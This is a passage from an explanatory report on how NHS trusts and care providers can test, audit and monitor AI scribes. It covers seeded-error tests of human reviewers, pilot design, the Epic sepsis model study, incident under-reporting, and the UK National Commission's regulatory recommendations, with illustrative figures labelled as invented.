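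Green's criticism therefore applies well to a hazard log that lists "clinician review" without a figure for how many errors it catches. The claim that people cannot do the task at all is harder to defend, since reviewers removed most of the serious errors from speech recognition notes. If a trust measures how many errors its own reviewers catch and refuses a system when they catch too few, it has largely done what Green proposed.

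### Testing reviewers with known errors

Security services already test X-ray screeners with fictional threats. Software can project a threat into an image at an unpredictable moment, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught it. The EDPS suggests that similar methods could keep people alert when they oversee automated decisions.

A health or care purchaser can adapt the idea as a seeded-error test, in which it places known errors in AI outputs and measures how many its reviewers find. The test needs fictional patients and a separate copy of the software, because an error that a reviewer missed in a real record could harm a patient.

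The errors should resemble those that scribes make. The medication test described earlier provides good examples. The researchers compared 2,160 items with a human record and found 46 wrong. In one, the scribe recorded a patient who was allergic to prawns as having no known allergies. The physicians in the two-month pilot graded errors from 0 to 5 by the harm they could cause if nobody corrected them, and sorted them into accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (invented statements) and bias. The trust and the council could use the same scale. The grades below are illustrative.

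| Seeded error | Harm if it stays, 0–5 | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A prawn allergy becomes "no known allergies" | 5 | The recording or the existing record |
| A remark about feeling low becomes suicidal thoughts | 5 | Memory of the visit, or the recording |
| The draft omits that a man cannot get out of the bath alone | 4 | Memory of the visit, or the recording |
| A 145 mg tablet becomes 160 mg | 3 | The packet or medication list |
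| The draft attributes a daughter's opinion to her father | 3 | The recording |
| The draft misspells the name of a day centre | 1 | General knowledge |

Reviewers should be tested under the same conditions they have at work. A nurse has normally attended the visit, so giving her a stranger's transcript would make the task unrealistically hard. She could instead watch a filmed visit in the morning and receive the draft among her ordinary paperwork in the afternoon. If the trust gives her a quiet room and an hour for each draft, the task will be easier than it is at work.

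Before planting any errors, two people should check each draft against the film and correct the scribe's own mistakes, so that the test contains only errors they know about. They should also leave most drafts free of serious errors. In the medical experiments described above, the advice was wrong in 30% or 50% of cases, and a reviewer who sees that many errors may become unusually suspicious. If about one draft in twelve contains an error, as might happen in practice, she will have long stretches with nothing to find.

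A realistic error rate takes a lot of the nurses' time, however. To include 60 serious errors at a rate of 8%, the trust needs 750 reviewed drafts, or 30 for each of 25 nurses. If every film lasts ten minutes, each nurse spends five hours watching films, plus the time she needs to review the drafts. Putting errors in 20% of the drafts would reduce the number to 12 each, but would probably make the nurses seem better at catching errors than they are.

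Scorers who don't know which nurse reviewed each draft then count how many errors reviewers corrected properly and how many they missed. They also count false corrections, where a reviewer changes a true statement into a false one. Only this count would show the harm done by a reviewer who found every seeded error by deleting anything she felt unsure about.

The software can log how long each review took and whether the nurse opened the recording, which helps to show which step failed. Nurses who never opened the recording may not have realised that anything needed checking, while those who opened it and still approved the wrong strength failed to recognise the error. The trust could also randomly give half its reviewers a version that links each sentence to the recording, to test whether the link improves detection enough to justify buying it.

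The trust should get staff's consent to take part. It can tell them that some drafts over the next few weeks will contain deliberate errors, without saying which, and promise not to use individual results for discipline or appraisal. It should keep that promise, since the EDPS warns that organisations too easily blame the person operating a system for failures in design, training or workload. Afterwards, the trust should show each nurse the errors she missed and what would have revealed them. Knowing about the test will probably make nurses more careful than usual, so the result may overstate how many errors they normally catch.

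A care home whose sensors produce alerts rather than drafts needs a different exercise. If the night staff agree beforehand, a manager could trigger a test alert at three in the morning and time the response. Testing for missed events is harder. A member of staff could lie on a mat in an empty room to find out whether the sensor detects them and what anyone does if it does not. The home would need cover for its residents during the test.

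### What the results mean in errors and hours

As an example with invented rates, suppose staff produce 1,000 notes with the scribe, and 80 of the drafts (8%) contain one serious error each. If reviewers find 70% of the errors, 24 remain, and if they find 40%, 48 remain. If reviewers also introduce a serious error into 2% of the 920 drafts that had none, that adds about 18 errors.

| | Reviewers find 70% | Reviewers find 40% |
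|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 80 | 80 |
| Errors found and corrected | 56 | 32 |
| Errors that remain | 24 | 48 |
| New errors from false corrections | 18 | 18 |
| Faulty notes in the record | 42 | 66 |

A purchaser that ignored false corrections would underestimate the faulty notes by more than two-fifths in the first case.

If the nurses find 42 of the 60 seeded errors, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. Between 16 and 34 of the 80 faulty drafts might therefore keep their errors. The true range is probably wider, because results from the same reviewer are not independent. The trust should also check a sample of notes that staff wrote without AI. If those contain serious errors at a similar rate, the scribe may be no worse than current practice.

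Catching more errors usually takes longer. *For the record* reports a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft in simulation. Suppose a careful check takes that long and finds 70% of errors, while a quick read takes 2.5 minutes and finds 40%. If the nurse would otherwise spend eight minutes writing the note, the quick read saves 5.5 minutes per note and the careful check saves 3.5. Over 1,000 notes, the quick read saves about 92 hours and the careful check about 58. The careful check therefore takes about 33 hours more and catches 24 more errors, which is roughly 83 minutes of nursing time for each extra error caught. The eight minutes, the quick read time and both detection rates are again invented.

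In practice, AI may save too little time to leave time for much checking. Researchers at New York University found that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds on each reply to a patient, and TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* notes that reviewing and editing might cancel out longer-term gains. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found drafts could add editing work in some cases. The cardiology clinic with the plant care error reported about 30% less documentation time per visit, but that figure came from its own first evaluation.

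A purchaser can focus review on the statements where errors matter most. The trust could have nurses check every medicine and allergy and read the rest more quickly, just as the council could name statements that social workers must always check. The trust can use the seeded-error test to find out whether this catches the errors graded 4 and 5 nearly as well as a full check. If even a full check misses too many of them, the trust can ask the supplier for a software control, allow more time for each draft, or stop using the scribe for those visits. Each of these reduces the time saving that the business case relied on, so the trust needs the test result before it signs the contract.

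## What is checked during a pilot and in live use?

A seeded-error test measures how well reviewers find errors chosen for the test. In a pilot, staff use the system with real patients and their usual workload, so the purchaser can see which errors the system makes in the purchaser's own services and what staff do about them. The software, staff and patients keep changing after the pilot, so the checks have to continue for as long as the system is in use.

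### What a pilot adds, and what it does not excuse

In version 3 of its scribe guidance, NHS England limits pilots to four months and forbids using them to bypass compliance. The supplier must still meet every requirement during a pilot. Before the pilot starts, the purchaser should seek assurance from its integrated care board, the body that plans NHS services for the area. These rules are sensible because leaving an allergy out of a patient's notes is just as dangerous in a pilot as in full use.

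A four-month pilot is long enough to find common problems, but it can miss rare ones. Suppose 20 nurses each produce 30 drafts a week with the invented scribe. In 17 weeks they will produce about 10,000 drafts, and an audit of 400 would give a fair estimate of how often an error occurs if it affects one draft in 20. An error that affects one draft in 5,000 would occur only about twice, and the audit would probably include neither draft. If the trust then extended the scribe to all its teams and produced 2,000 drafts a week, that error would occur about 20 times a year.

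Pilots also tend to make a product look better than it is. The first users are often volunteers who like new technology, and the supplier's trainers may be there to help them. The trust could include a team that did not volunteer, and give nurses in the pilot no more time for checking than they will have in live use.

For the first two or three weeks, nurses could keep writing their own notes while the scribe produces drafts that never enter the record. This takes extra time, but it lets the trust compare two accounts of the same visit without exposing patients to the scribe's mistakes. The trust also gets a baseline for how often the nurses' own notes are wrong.

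The trust and the council should decide before the pilot which results would make them stop it. By the fourth month, staff will have got used to the product and managers may already have announced the savings.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of hospital data contradicting a maker's figures concerns software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, offered the model as part of those systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an area under the curve of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

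They also calculated that, at a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 stays in which the patient had sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of those, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so clinicians were already treating most of the patients it flagged correctly.

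Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. In 2022 it revised the model and recommended that hospitals first train it on their own patients' data. In doing so, Epic partly conceded the researchers' point, because results from other hospitals could not show how the model would perform in a new one.

The study covered one hospital system and an older kind of AI, so its results can't be used to judge the accuracy of scribes. But it does show how long a product can be in wide use before anyone outside the company publishes a thorough check. The Michigan researchers could compare each score with records of who had developed sepsis. Purchasers of scribes lack such records, so somebody usually has to listen to the recording to find out whether a note is right.

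### What a purchaser can measure

NHS England suggests three forms of monitoring that do not depend on the manufacturer: error reporting, tracking how staff use the service, and comparing the supplier's reported figures with those the purchaser observes. It also calls for continuing audits of clinical documentation, but does not set a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
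|---|---|---|
| Approved notes compared with recordings | How many errors reach the record | The recording lacks anything the nurse saw but nobody said |
| Edits and overrides | How often staff change or reject the output | Changes of style count as much as corrections |
| Time from opening to approval | Which notes nobody could have read in full | A nurse may leave a draft open while she does something else |
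| Outputs approved unopened | Approvals without any review | A nurse can open a draft without reading it |
| Out-of-scope outputs | Whether the product's limits hold with real users | A word search misses unusual phrasing |
| Incident reports | Harm and near misses that staff noticed | A low count may mean that staff do not report |
| Results by patient group | Whether some people's records contain more errors | Small groups give unreliable rates |
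| Drills of the stop control | Whether staff can stop the system and carry on working | Staff who expect a drill perform better |

The times in the log are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. At about 240 words a minute, a 300-word summary takes 75 seconds to read. A nurse who approves it after ten seconds has not read it all, but one who approves it after five minutes may have spent that time on a phone call. The trust could count how many approvals were too quick for a full reading, and ask why. If most come at the end of the day, the nurses probably need more time rather than more training.

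NHS England warns that scribes may work less well with some accents and dialects, with people who speak English as a second language, and with people who have speech disorders. A random sample may contain too few of these people to show a difference. If 20 of 200 audited notes concern people with a speech disorder and none contains a serious error, the true rate of serious errors for that group could still be as high as 14%. The trust would have to audit more notes from these groups than a random sample would include.

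Comparing notes with recordings cannot detect information that patients withhold. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* mentions a University of Edinburgh study which found that patients could be less likely to disclose sensitive information, such as past substance abuse, if they knew that AI was processing the consultation. The trust could check whether notes mention alcohol or drugs less often than before it introduced the scribe, though a fall could have other causes. NHS England also asks purchasers to monitor whether any patient groups hesitate to seek care because they object to the technology.

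To test the stop control, a team leader could switch the scribe off for her team one afternoon, without calling the supplier, and time how long it takes. She would then check that her nurses can still write notes and that the software has neither lost nor filed the drafts awaiting approval. A second drill could test whether the trust can trace mistakes in notes already filed and letters already sent. The trust would pick a past update and try to list every note and letter the scribe drafted with that version. If it can't produce the list within a day or so, it would struggle to correct the records after a faulty update.

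A care home with movement sensors, which produce no drafts to audit, can measure how long a carer takes to reach the room after an alert, how many alerts nobody answers, and how many falls the sensors missed but staff discovered.

### Why a falling edit rate is ambiguous

Suppose that nurses correct serious errors in 8% of the scribe's drafts in the first month and 4% in the sixth. This could mean that the scribe has improved, as the supplier may claim, or equally that the nurses are checking less carefully. The correction rate is the share of drafts with a serious error multiplied by the share of those errors that nurses correct, so a fall in either reduces it. The table gives invented figures for both explanations.

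| | First month | Sixth month, if drafts improved | Sixth month, if checking weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of these that nurses correct | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Drafts corrected | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Faulty notes left in the record | 2% | 1% | 6% |

The software's log contains only the figures in the third row, which are the same in both cases. The trust has to compare a random sample of approved notes with the recordings to find the figures in the last row. In a sample of 200, it would expect about two faulty notes if the drafts had improved and 12 if checking had weakened. Two faulty notes would give a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 3.6% for the true rate, and 12 would give about 3% to 10%. Each interval excludes the rate expected under the other explanation.

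If the auditors also have the first drafts, they can estimate the share of faulty drafts that nurses correct. If 20 of the 200 drafts contained a serious error and 12 still did after approval, the nurses corrected 40% of the faulty drafts. But with only 20 faulty drafts, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 64%. After four months of audits at the same rates, the trust would have 80 faulty drafts, and the interval would narrow to about 29% to 52%. Comparing all three versions would also reveal errors that the nurses introduced.

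Auditors need to separate corrections from changes of style and from additions, such as a nurse's remark that a patient's ankle was swollen.

It makes sense to audit a larger share of suspicious notes if the trust adjusts the results. Suppose nurses approve 10% of notes in under ten seconds. The trust audits 100 of these and 100 of the rest, and finds 12 faulty notes in the first group and three in the second. A simple average gives an error rate of 7.5%. Weighting each group by its share of all notes gives 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 3%, or 3.9%. The quick approvals would still account for nearly a third of faulty notes.

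All of this depends on the trust keeping some recordings until the auditors have finished with them. It could keep the audio from a random sample of visits for a few weeks and delete the rest sooner, as long as its data protection assessment covers this and patients know about it.

### What the maker has to monitor

If the product is a medical device, its maker must run a post-market surveillance system, use the findings in its risk management, and investigate and correct problems. It must also send the MHRA trend reports, periodic summaries and reports of serious incidents. Serious incidents include events that led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, so a missing penicillin allergy that a pharmacist notices in time could count. Great Britain strengthened its surveillance rules on 16 June 2025, and makers now generally have 15 days to report a serious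 incident, or less if someone has died or there is a serious threat to public health.

A maker can investigate only the errors it hears about. When a nurse corrects a wrong dose without reporting it, neither the maker nor the regulator learns of the error. The trust could regularly send the maker a summary of what its auditors and reviewers found, with the patients' details removed.

Device law requires none of this for a scribe that is not a device, so the contract has to require it. Suppliers on the national registry do have to explain how they monitor and report performance. Staff can report problems through their own organisation's incident system, which feeds into the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, a national NHS database.

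An update can change a product's regulatory status, and NHS England expects purchasers to have a process for reviewing changes in functionality to determine whether this has happened. If an update adds a panel of possible causes for the patient's symptoms, and the maker advertises it, the scribe has probably become a medical device, even though the parts that nurses already used haven't changed. The trust should keep the panel switched off and ask the maker for evidence of registration and, if the product is now in class IIa, of certification.

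A product can also lose its status as a device. A maker that registered a plain summariser in class I to join the national registry may now conclude that it is not a device, and stop its formal surveillance. The purchaser would then lose a source of safety information, even though the software had not changed. Purchasers should therefore require suppliers to tell them if they withdraw a registration.

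### Missing incident reports and the safety investigation

The MHRA received only five Yellow Card reports about ambient voice products (AI scribes) in 12 months, according to a Health Service Journal account shared by Patient Safety Learning. The reports concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. Experts told the journal that many providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. Eastern Eye reported that about 40% of UK GPs were using AI scribes by September 2026. With such wide use, the low number of reports is more likely to reflect under-reporting than safety.

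The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) gave similar reasons for the investigation it launched in August 2026. In *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, HSSIB explains that adoption is accelerating while the safety implications are not fully understood, and that published work has concentrated on efficiency. It also found signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are too immature for anyone to be confident that new risks are being identified.

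HSSIB has invited patients, families and staff to contribute to its investigation, which covers acute hospital care for adults. The investigation should report in summer 2027, so purchasers have no findings to use yet. Mills & Reeve expect it to deal with scribes that are not medical devices. The firm infers this from HSSIB's plan to use an analysis framework for generic AI systems, but the framework is a method of analysis, and HSSIB has not limited the investigation to products that are medical devices or to products that are not.

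HSSIB's earlier investigation into electronic prescribing, *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks*, suggests what HSSIB might find. The investigation found unwarranted variation in how hospitals comply with digital safety standards, and a lack of national oversight to make compliance consistent. It also found confusion about the roles of the Care Quality Commission and the MHRA. Hospitals did not consistently share what they learned about safety. Prescribing software is an established technology, so it would be surprising if AI scribes had fewer of these problems.

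HSSIB may no longer exist to follow up its recommendations. James Titcombe, chief executive of the charity Patient Safety Watch, warns that health care risks losing its capacity for this kind of system-wide investigation when it needs it most.

### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory group. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The recommendations would shift regulation from a single approval towards checks throughout a product's working life.

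MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports 761 responses to a public call. Between 61% and 68% of each main group of respondents disagreed that current post-market surveillance is sufficient. Even among industry respondents, only 23% thought it was. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not represent the public or the NHS as a whole, but the agreement between developers and patients is striking. They disagreed about the framework's effect on innovation. Among patients and the public, 77% called it too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it restrictive to some degree.

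Respondents also strongly agreed that people should keep responsibility for clinical judgement. The Health Foundation, a charity that carried out research for the Commission, held separate workshops with 78 members of the public. Participants saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI, and accuracy was their top priority. A purchaser that can show how many errors its reviewers catch would have evidence to give them on both.

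The Commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Health services would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits until it had proved safe and effective in practice. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that this could be done in partnership with providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls. A hospital that agreed to be an early site would produce the evidence for full authorisation and would need staff to do so. Later buyers could use its results but would still have to check that their own patients and working practices were similar.

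The Commission wants AI devices to be monitored continuously in real use after authorisation, with more regular reports on their performance. The MHRA's chief executive told the BBC that, unlike most medical products, these "learn, they adapt, they drift". A typical AI scribe changes mainly when its supplier replaces the model or someone alters the settings, but the purchaser has just as much reason to keep checking it.

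The Commission also wants to make some of these changes easier. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes the Commission's sixth recommendation, on predetermined change control plans, which the FDA already uses. In such a plan, a maker sets out in advance the changes it intends to make and their limits. Once the regulator approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time. Patients would get improvements sooner, but a hospital could receive an update that no regulator had examined individually. The hospital would need to see the plan to know what might change.

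The Commission is concerned that makers classify many AI devices as class I themselves, which leaves a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. The same concern has come up repeatedly with AI scribes. The Commission suggests that some of these products need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them. But the MHRA's July guidance has already put plain summarisers outside device law, so tighter rules for class I would not apply to them. The Commission also recommends updating the definition of a medical device, which could in theory bring them back under it.

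The industry expects lighter oversight. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* welcomes a proposal to regulate the specific medical functions within products such as scribes, and more clarity about when administrative tools are not medical devices. If a scribe summarises visits and suggests diagnoses, oversight would concentrate on the diagnoses. This is proportionate up to a point, but a suggested diagnosis may depend on the summary. If the summary leaves out chest pain, the diagnosis will probably be wrong too.

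Another proposal is that contracts between makers and healthcare providers should set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. The Commission hopes this will prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". In the invented purchase, the contract could require the supplier to block approval until somebody has confirmed the allergies field, and the trust to give each nurse enough time to check it.

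The Commission also wants national health departments to develop an AI readiness toolbox. Providers could use it to work out whether they are ready to deploy a particular product, what risk controls they need and who should govern it. Providers that share their own methods would get access to a collection of other providers' practice. This could be very useful to a small trust, especially if the collection included audit results as well as policies.

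HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) welcomes another proposal, that the MHRA should advise makers of AI devices on human factors in design and testing. Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment and each other. Good guidance might lead more makers to test whether tired clinicians notice their products' errors, but again it would apply only to devices.

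### The government's response, and who will do the monitoring

The government confirmed on 6 October 2026 that it would take forward all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). It has committed to new legislation and guidance on AI devices and to stronger assurance after they reach the market. The MHRA also opened applications for a third phase of its AI Airlock, with themes drawn from the Commission's work.

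Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists ten priorities the MHRA has set for the next year, including risk controls for real-world deployment, workforce training and a culture of reporting. These priorities do not change the law immediately, so a trust that buys an AI scribe now has to rely on the existing rules and its own contract.

Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed. Her doubt is reasonable. According to Mondaq's account, the recommendations are likely to increase the burden on providers, which would have to collect performance data and respond to it. Most NHS deployments with assurance data in early 2025 lacked both required safety case reports, and monitoring takes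 more continuous work than filing a report.

If listening to a recording and comparing it with the note takes half an hour, the audit described above would take 100 hours a month for 200 notes, well over half of a full-time post. The auditor also needs enough clinical knowledge to recognise a wrong dose. A trust whose scribe saves three minutes on each of 2,000 notes a week would gain about 430 hours a month. It could set some of that time aside for the audit, but not if managers have already filled every saved hour with appointments.

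American hospitals have started to assign the responsibility. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* cites a December 2025 CHIME Foundation survey that found 84% of responding healthcare organisations had an AI governance committee. A committee can demand an audit but still needs someone to listen to the recordings.

Outside firms can do some of the checking. Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says that performance can change once a system is in routine use. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Epic case supports it. Such a firm can track error rates and updates across many hospitals at once, but it would find it harder to learn why nurses in one team approve notes without opening them.

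ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argues that institutions need to ask whether people are using a system safely "here, by these people, for this purpose". A small care provider may have nobody to answer that. Several could share an auditor, as they could share test scripts, and rotate her between their services. Where even that is impossible, a provider can limit the system to as many staff as its manager can realistically check.
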